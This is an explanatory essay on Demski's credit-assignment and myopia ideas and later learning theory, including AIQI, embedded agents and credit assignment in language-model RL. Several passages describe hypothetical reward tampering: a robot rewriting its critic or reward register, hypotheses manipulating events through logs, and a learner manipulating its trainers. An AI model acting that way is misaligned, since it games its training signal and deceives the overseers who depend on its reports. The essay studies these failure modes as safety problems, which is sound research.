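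Demski saw that even consistent weights do not guarantee full agency. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take a second box as well, which always holds $1,000. Suppose the predictor knows about as much about the agent as the agent does. To learn, the agent sometimes has to choose at random, and the predictor can't foresee those choices. In such trials taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, so the agent learns to take both. (Demski's post swaps the names of the two choices in a couple of places, but this is clearly what he means.)

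If the game repeats, a reputation for taking one box is valuable unless the games are far apart. With *c* = 0.99, a million dollars 700 steps away counts for about $880, less than the extra $1,000 now. Yet the same agent would want to take one box in future games, and would gladly commit itself to doing so. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it deals with environments where rewards depend on what the agent has done, whereas here they depend on what the predictor expects it to do. Conversely, *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) warns that agents with purely short-term goals might still act for the long term if they reason that other agents like them will choose as they do.

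Demski therefore also described myopia more broadly, as refusing some Pareto improvements, which are changes that serve some of the agent's decisions better and none worse, judged by each decision's own weights. The prisoner's dilemma above is close to an example. An agent that always defects earns −½ per step and one that always cooperates earns 0, so switching from defecting to cooperating would raise every reward except the first.

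He ended the October post by conjecturing that no learning system yields full agency, in the sense of eventually learning to take all the Pareto improvements. In September he had said he was not making a conjecture of this kind. He based it on an analogy with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies what behaviour incentives can bring about, which often finds that a system can't achieve every desired result at once. He admitted that the conjecture was vague, since he hadn't defined what learning to take all the improvements means. He also gave a reason to doubt it. An agent whose later decisions will undo its earlier plans has a motive to change itself until they agree. If agents close to full agency tend to reach it by themselves, training only has to get them close.

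### Where a learner gets its direction

The second half of *The Credit Assignment Problem* offers a route to the conjecture. Demski uses "gradient" loosely, for any direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. His argument has four steps:

1. A learner that predicts gets gradients for free, because the outcome shows how every possible prediction would have scored.
2. A learner that acts doesn't, because it never sees the results of the actions it did not take.
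3. A learner that acts must therefore get its gradients from something that already has them, by first learning to predict reward.
4. Those predictions then determine which actions look good, so the learner must keep them out of reach of its goals.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 70%, and it rains. Its loss is 0.36 on the usual logarithmic measure. It can calculate that the loss would have been 0.22 at 80% and 0.11 at 90%, so it knows to give rain a higher probability. Now suppose the robot takes the left corridor and arrives in nine minutes. Even if it knows for certain that the corridor caused the nine minutes, it can't tell whether to take that corridor more often, because it doesn't know how long the right corridor would have taken. Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. Policy-gradient methods overcome this gap by averaging over many noisy tries, as he later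 acknowledged.

One commenter doubted that the two kinds of learning differ. According to predictive processing, a theory of the brain, perception and movement are both ways of reducing prediction error. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts that the hand is at the cup, and the muscles make the prediction true. The theory would therefore seem to need only one learning process, where Demski has two. Demski agreed that it at least tries to cross the gap, but felt that it obscured the problem more than it solved it. Even its defenders say that the difficulty shifts to learning the right predictions. The brain still has to learn to predict a hand at the cup rather than a hand at rest, though either prediction would be accurate if the hand did as predicted.

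### Evolution as a counterexample

Demski names evolution as a process that does learn to act directly. It changes how organisms behave without predicting anything, and its gradient is the number of offspring each genome actually leaves. He doesn't think engineers can copy this, because artificial evolution needs somebody to decide which candidates reproduce, as a dog breeder does. Shah replied that a good reward function settles that. Demski answered that it still doesn't identify which of the learner's many actions earned the reward.

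Animals cannot use evolution's gradient to learn during their own lives either, because it works through some of them dying. Demski concludes that if learning to act requires separate beliefs, evolved animals need them too. He also argues that a lifetime is not an episode, because parents and grandparents affect how well later generations do.

Evolution seems to be myopic in any case. Suppose 100 organisms normally have two offspring each, and half of them carry a certain gene. If the gene doubles its carriers' offspring to four, carriers make up 200 of the next 300 organisms. If it instead cuts everyone else's offspring to one, carriers make up 100 of the next 150. Their share is two-thirds either way, so selection favours both genes equally, although the first produces a next generation twice as large. A gene like the second could in principle spread until the species died out.

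The commenter Ofer thought that evolutionary algorithms would nevertheless tend to produce non-myopic learners. He argued that if some members of a population carry a parameter that makes the next question easier, they should do better on that question, and the parameter should spread. Demski replied that if the whole population answers the same questions, the next one gets easier for everybody, so carriers gain no advantage. Ofer called his own example "utterly confused and incorrect", and on 9 November, the day after the essay appeared, he added a retraction to his comment on *Partial Agency*.

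Ofer may have conceded too much. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. In large populations, learners often sacrificed present accuracy to make later predictions easier, which they had almost never done under gradient descent alone. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so it kept the benefit of its sacrifice. When the researchers rotated learners among the copies, the benefit went to the next occupant and the behaviour mostly disappeared, though cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still reached 20% with ten learners and a replacement round after every step. Demski's reply is therefore right for a population that shares its questions, but Ofer's original conclusion can hold when each member lives with the effects of its own answers. Rotation did not work well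 in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster.

### Keeping beliefs out of reach

An actor-critic learner shows most clearly why beliefs need protection, because it judges actions by whether the critic's estimate of future reward goes up. Suppose the robot finds an action that rewrites the critic so that its next estimate is 100 too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action gets 99 units of undeserved credit, and the robot will repeat it instead of delivering parcels. Demski concludes that we seem "doomed" to a two-level system, in which the learner trains beliefs for accuracy alone and the policy uses those beliefs but can't change them.

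Demski has several complaints about such a system. A minor one is that it is inelegant to run two learning processes when one should be enough. A more practical one is that goals should influence what the system predicts. The robot can't forecast the movements of every pigeon on its route, and whether it should forecast its battery level depends on what it is trying to do. But if the policy can decide where prediction effort goes, it may also withhold effort from forecasts that would show it performing badly.

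Demski also complains that two-level systems come with weak guarantees. Logical induction, a theory developed at MIRI, describes how a reasoner can assign improving probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove. Decision theories built on it learn their beliefs but act on them by a fixed rule, as AIXI does. Their predictions have good guarantees, but one can say little about their actions except that they are best according to those beliefs. A robot that starts out nearly certain that opening a door will blow it up never opens one, so it never finds out whether it was right, yet it acts optimally by its own beliefs for its whole life. Demski contrasts this with the complete class theorem of classical decision theory, which says, roughly, that any decision rule that no other rule beats in every situation acts as if it had probabilities and maximised expected utility. The theorem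 gives a practical reason for having beliefs, whereas a two-level learner has to assume them from the start.

His last complaint is about "tiling", the ability of an agent to build successors that share its design. An agent that pursues utility in one part and accuracy in another looks to him like two agents, and he doubts that the first would choose to preserve the second. The first would destroy what made it an agent if it broke free of the arrangement.

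One commenter answered that he wanted his own beliefs to be accurate and thought of them as a tool, like a pocket calculator, which doesn't need to share his goals. This seems right for an agent that already understands how false beliefs would harm it. It is less helpful for a learner like the robot above, which lacks that understanding and repeats whatever the critic rates highly. The commenter suggested that brains let goals influence beliefs somewhat but make outright corruption difficult. Demski broadly agreed, and added that corruption is harder if the beliefs include accurate knowledge of what the policy is doing.

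Another commenter objected that a predictor is not an agent, because it follows a procedure that tends to increase its accuracy but doesn't search for ways to maximise it. Demski agreed and said he had overdramatised. He now described an agent built on machinery that is not an agent and never plans ahead. This description no longer involves two rival agents, but he still thought the machinery needed protection. He also thought a highly capable agent should be able to choose its own steps of reasoning, as people do when they solve an integral, but he didn't see how to permit this safely.

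Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that her own approach had no such separation. Her "fuzzy" beliefs, which she later developed into infra-Bayesianism, allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The agent plans for the worst case among the possibilities these hypotheses leave open. How it should update its beliefs depends on its utility function. A simplified case shows why. The robot will receive message A or B, each with probability ½, and it considers two hypotheses about the world. After A, it can take a risky route, worth 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, or a safe route worth 4 under both.

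If B would be worth nothing under either hypothesis, the risky route has a worst-case expected value of 0 and the safe one 2, so the robot should play safe. Now let B be worth 10 under the second hypothesis only. The risky plan is then worth 5 under both hypotheses:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5.

The safe plan is worth 2 in its worst case, so after message A the robot should now take the risk. The right choice after A depends on how good things would have been after B, which never happened. The robot can stick to the better plan only if its updated beliefs include that information about utility.

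Kosoy's reply shows that beliefs and goals need not be separate in the way Demski supposed. Her hypotheses also don't have to describe the whole world correctly, which fits his aim of not assuming a grain of truth. However, in her approach utility enters the agent's beliefs through a fixed formula that the policy can't rewrite, and the agent still learns through hypotheses about the world. So she addresses his complaint about separation but doesn't show that an agent can learn to act without a model.

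Demski then connects the argument to his conjecture. If learning to act always requires a model, and models always lead to some form of myopia, then no learning system yields full agency. His evidence for the second condition is that even decision theories based on logical induction fail a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can out-compute the predictor. Before choosing, such an agent can work out what the predictor did, so it treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty. Choosing a general policy before working out the prediction helps, but Demski says that for any particular version of this fix, one can construct another problem that defeats it. He adds that he does not believe the whole argument with high probability.

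## Later work on the essay's questions, 2020 to 2026

In the 2019 essay, Demski worried mainly that a learner's goals would corrupt its beliefs, but in February 2020 he described a way for beliefs to go wrong even when goals play no part.

Bayes' rule favours a hypothesis that predicts better than its rivals, even if it predicts poorly. For example, a forecasting system might give equal weight to two hypotheses that each normally give 90% to what actually happens. The system also writes diagnostic logs, which people read. One hypothesis prints an odd stock tip in the logs, and people act on it, causing an event to which this hypothesis gave 80% and the other 10%. The odds move from even to 8 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that caused the event, although it predicted less well than usual and the system as a whole gave the event only 45%. If that hypothesis had used the logs to make the world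 easier to predict, the other would have gained just as much and the odds would have stayed even.

Demski compares this to a gene that spreads because it harms its carriers less than it harms everyone else. In 2019 he had argued that a hypothesis which makes later questions easy loses out to parasites. Both cases follow from selection by relative success, which discourages manipulation that helps everyone and favours manipulation that hurts rivals more than the manipulator.

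The damage in the example is limited, because once the manipulator holds nearly all the weight, the system also gives such events a probability of nearly 80%. The system would keep making large prediction errors only if new manipulators kept appearing. Demski told a commenter that the logs aren't essential, since hypotheses can also influence events through decisions that people base on the forecasts. He was less sure that his argument applies to neural networks, where gradient descent adjusts one set of weights instead of comparing rival hypotheses. It would apply more directly if a large network works like a collection of competing subnetworks, an idea known as the lottery ticket hypothesis.

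### Separate training signals

Training beliefs on reward can teach an agent not to notice bad events. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes (2021) imagines a man whose whole brain learns by backpropagation to make bad events less likely. On a camping trip, the man hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a spider running at him. Afterwards he finds camping there less appealing, as intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes cites Demski's two-level system as the way to avoid this, and says that brains do a lot of processing that the main reward signal doesn't train.

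Byrnes also gives a reason for separate signals that is unrelated to protecting beliefs. A songbird has to learn how to sing and decide how much to practise. If one signal trained both and rewarded better songs, a bird that sang badly would find practice unrewarding and go foraging. If the signal rewarded worse songs, the bird would have a reason to sing badly. Rewarding improvement would fail too, because a bad singer that improved slowly would get little reward for practising. In real birds, one signal goes to the part of the brain that controls the song and a different one goes to the part that chooses whether to practise. This wiring solves part of the credit assignment problem, but it came from evolution, and Byrnes doesn't explain how a learner could find it for itself.

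Like the commenter who compared beliefs to a pocket calculator, Byrnes thinks an agent with such divided aims could still choose to preserve its own design. But he expects a dangerous stage in training, which he calls the "Fraught Valley", when the planning part can undermine the other parts but doesn't yet understand why it shouldn't. The robot that rewrites its own critic is an example.

### Feedback on hypotheses

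Demski later made a more general argument about feedback. In reinforcement learning, feedback covers only rewards and observations, and the learner forms its own hypotheses about what produces them. Demski calls this partial feedback and argues that it never rules out every unwanted hypothesis. The delivery robot might consider both the hypothesis that it gets reward for delivering parcels and the hypothesis that it gets reward for whatever raises the number in its reward register. As long as it only delivers parcels, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the odds between them never change. If it ever tampers with the register, the second hypothesis will predict the reward correctly, so its trainers can't use reward to teach it that this hypothesis is wrong.

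With what Demski calls complete feedback, the trainers could act on the hypotheses themselves. He explains this in terms of logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market where "traders" bet on statements and gain influence over the prices when their bets pay off. The trainers can add any trader they like, so they could suppress the tampering hypothesis by adding one that works out all of that hypothesis's bets and cancels them. The system would also need some idea of which feedback is legitimate, so that it doesn't count on approval it could get by manipulating its trainers.

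Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety but far from sufficient, since so much depends on the trainers recognising bad hypotheses. He doesn't think training for accuracy alone is safe either, because a hypothesis can learn to use its predictions as actions. A commenter set that problem aside, arguing that the part of the system that holds beliefs could be limited to simple kinds of model, but suggested that the trainers might be working against the learner's own training. If they edit a system that constantly adjusts itself to predict better, and the edit makes its predictions worse, its adjustments may bypass the edit. Demski had not worked out the mathematics, and whether such a system could have good learning guarantees was an open question. Complete feedback moves some of the work of credit assignment from the learner to the trainers, who would have to know which parts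 deserve credit.

His more recent work returns to tiling, the problem of how an agent's design can survive in its successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. An agent following this theory acts on the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Demski explains in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) that the 2025 paper treated self-modification as a separate class of action with known and certain effects. In a sequel, any action may disrupt the agent's computation. This is closer to an embedded agent's situation, since a fall down the stairs can alter a robot as much as deliberate self-modification can.

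### Agents that predict their own actions

In November 2025, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Marcus Hutter, published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which extends the theory of AIXI to agents inside their world. AIXI's hypotheses describe how an environment responds to actions. The paper instead uses hypotheses about whole "universes" that contain the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Its choices then become evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents like it.

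This can change what the agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. An agent that thinks its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability *p* expects 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 4(1 − *p*) from defecting, so it cooperates if *p* is above two-thirds.

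Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents, if they have a grain of truth, converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best one according to its own beliefs. They don't assume that the world is ergodic or stationary. They provide the grain of truth with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself.

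Their paper supports Demski's view that acting well requires a model, at least where other agents are learning too. A model-free learner adjusts to what worked in the past, but by the time it adjusts, the other agents have changed. However, a policy can be the best one according to the agent's own beliefs and still be poor. The robot that never opens a door because it expects an explosion could be in a subjective equilibrium for its whole life.

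### A universal agent without a world model

In 2019 Demski wanted an "AIXI of model-free learning". In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) offer a strong candidate, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). They present it as the answer to an open problem in AIXI theory, where all the established optimal agents had relied on explicit models of the environment.

AIQI predicts its own return, which is the total of its future rewards, discounted by γ per step and scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

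*R*ₜ = (1 − γ)(*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …).

To make this manageable, AIQI counts only the next *H* rewards and rounds the result down to one of *M* evenly spaced levels. For each available action, it uses everything that has happened so far to assign a probability to every level, then computes the average. It usually takes the action with the highest average, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

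Suppose the robot's battery is low. The robot gives recharging a 70% chance of a return of 0.4 and a 30% chance of 0.2, which averages 0.34. It gives carrying on an even chance of 0.5 or 0, which averages 0.25, so it recharges. It never has to predict what it will see on the way or plan a route.

The probabilities come from a Bayesian mixture of return predictors. Whenever the agent learns an actual return, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that the predictor gave to that return, then rescales the weights. Q-learning updates its table using its own estimate for the next state, while AIQI waits for the real rewards. Unlike Q-learning, AIQI also doesn't need to see the full state of the world or visit the same state twice, because its predictors use the whole history.

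The return from step 199 is still unknown at step 200, so Kim and Lee use *N* separate mixtures that take turns. Each handles every *N*th step, and *N* is at least *H*. If *N* and *H* are both 66, the mixture in use at step 200 last made a prediction at step 134. The return from that step depends on rewards up to step 199, all of which are known by step 200.

### The optimality theorem

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is "strong asymptotically ε-optimal". This means that, with probability one, there comes a time after which its expected return is always within ε of the best that any policy could achieve from the same point. If the best policy would earn 0.8 per step from then on, for example, and ε is 0.1, AIQI's expected return is at least 0.7. The theorem requires these settings:

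| Setting | Requirement | For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | At most ε(1 − γ)/10 | At most 0.001 |
| Return levels *M* | At least 10/[ε(1 − γ)] | At least 1,000 |
| Horizon *H* | γ^*H* at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | At least 66 steps |
| Period *N* | At least *H* + log(ε/5)/log γ | At least 104 steps |

The proof starts from the predictions. If the true return predictor is in the mixture, the mixture's predictions converge to the truth. Random exploration ensures that this also covers actions the agent doesn't favour. Once the predictions are accurate, the agent can gain very little by changing a single action and then carrying on as usual. Kim and Lee call this possible gain the one-step optimality gap, and they relate it to the agent's total shortfall from the best policy:

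shortfall now ≤ one-step gap + γ × expected shortfall at the next step.

Applying this repeatedly turns the total shortfall into a discounted sum of one-step gaps, plus a remainder that shrinks by a factor of γ each time. In the example, the difference between 104 and 66 allows 39 applications, which leave a remainder of 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. The limited horizon, rounding and random exploration add at most 0.02 each, and the proof allows another 0.02 for prediction errors, so the total is below 0.1.

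The theorem doesn't indicate how long this takes. If the robot has ten actions, it takes each unfavoured one about once in 10,000 steps. A given sequence of 39 such actions therefore has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁶. Because the proof has to cover sequences like that, it applies only once the predictions are accurate to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁷. A real learner might do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

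AIQI doesn't need episodes or an ergodic world, but the theorem compares it only with what is still possible from its current position. Reward lost to earlier irreversible accidents therefore doesn't count against it. If random exploration sends the robot down a staircase, AIQI is then compared with the best that a robot at the bottom of the stairs can do. If the fall destroys the robot, every policy gets the same reward from then on, so AIQI counts as optimal.

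Exploration does have a benefit, though. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal when ε is below ¼. AIXI can hold a false belief forever because acting on it never produces contrary evidence. Because AIQI explores, it would eventually open the door that the robot was afraid of.

### Self-reference and other people's data

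The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which here means that the mixture must include the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture. So AIQI faces self-reference even in a video game that it is entirely outside, where AIXI would not. For instance, if the mixture contained every computable predictor, the mixture itself would not be computable. The agent's behaviour might not be either, and then the mixture could lack the true predictor. Kim and Lee solve this problem with a reflective oracle, as Meulemans and colleagues do, and Kim and Lee also link it to embedded agency.

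AIQI can also fail when it learns from another policy's history. For example, a person might drive the robot by remote control and always park it for the day after recharging. On low-battery days without recharging, the driver delivers a nearby parcel, for a return of 0.3. On other days the robot starts with a full battery, and the driver makes a long delivery. Recharging always leads to a return of 0 under this driver, so AIQI would learn to expect that and choose the nearby parcel when the battery is low. A learner with a world model could work out that recharging fills the battery and that a full battery makes the long delivery possible.

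Kim and Lee prove that in some environments AIQI fails to learn near-optimal behaviour from such a history, although some other policy succeeds. By contrast, Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI can learn to act optimally from a given kind of history if any policy can.

AIQI was developed from Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that learns models of its environment and its own behaviour and uses both to estimate each action's value. Kim and Lee removed the environment model and predicted the values directly. Self-AIXI's original optimality proof relied on assumptions that they consider unjustified, and they show that adding random exploration makes those assumptions unnecessary.

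AIQI fulfils Demski's wish if "model-free" has its usual meaning, since it has no explicit model of the world, though some of the predictors in its mixture may simulate the world internally. It also goes well beyond Optimal Direct Policy Search, his 2019 candidate, which needs episodes. But it doesn't close the gradient gap. Its return predictor is a critic in Demski's sense, trained only for accuracy, and a fixed rule turns the predictions into actions, so AIQI is a two-level system. The theory also places the predictor outside the environment, where no action can corrupt it, and so doesn't address how to protect it. AIQI does answer Demski's complaint that two-level systems come with weak guarantees about their actions, although it needs the grain-of-truth assumption he had hoped to avoid.

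### Credit in language-model training

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a much simpler scheme. In GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the model answers the same question several times, and the trainer compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before rescaling. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, including those in a false start that the model later abandoned. The group average replaces a critic's learned prediction, but the trainer can compute it only by asking the same question repeatedly, so GRPO depends on the kind of reset that Demski counted as a built-in model.

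This works tolerably for short answers but less well for agents that use tools over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which covers research up to the end of July 2026, cites a software-task set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of correct later actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

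The survey lists 56 methods for assigning credit more finely, 31 of them for agents or a mixture of agents and reasoning. Some estimate the value of each token, and others use Shapley values, which a commenter suggested to Demski in 2019. The survey doesn't rank the methods, because the papers' results aren't comparable. Outside language models, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that the most common approach still assigns credit by how close in time an action is to its outcome. They think this may be too simple for complex environments. Demski had similarly called such weights a crude model.

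Language-model trainers can sometimes go back and try a different action, which Demski said an online learner can't do. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, if the trainer restores the exact situation before an action, runs both that action and an alternative, and keeps everything else about the procedure the same, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Feeding the earlier text back into the model isn't enough, because that doesn't restore the files or web pages the agent was working on.

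The survey also proves that text records alone may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent takes the stairs on half of all days and the lift on the others, and always arrives. If the lift is broken on exactly the days when the agent takes the stairs, and the stairs are always open, then always taking the stairs would succeed every day and always taking the lift only half the time. If instead the lift always works, and the stairs are closed on exactly the days when the agent takes the lift, those success rates are reversed. A record of only the agent's choices and arrivals is identical in both cases, so no method of assigning credit can use it to tell which choice is better.
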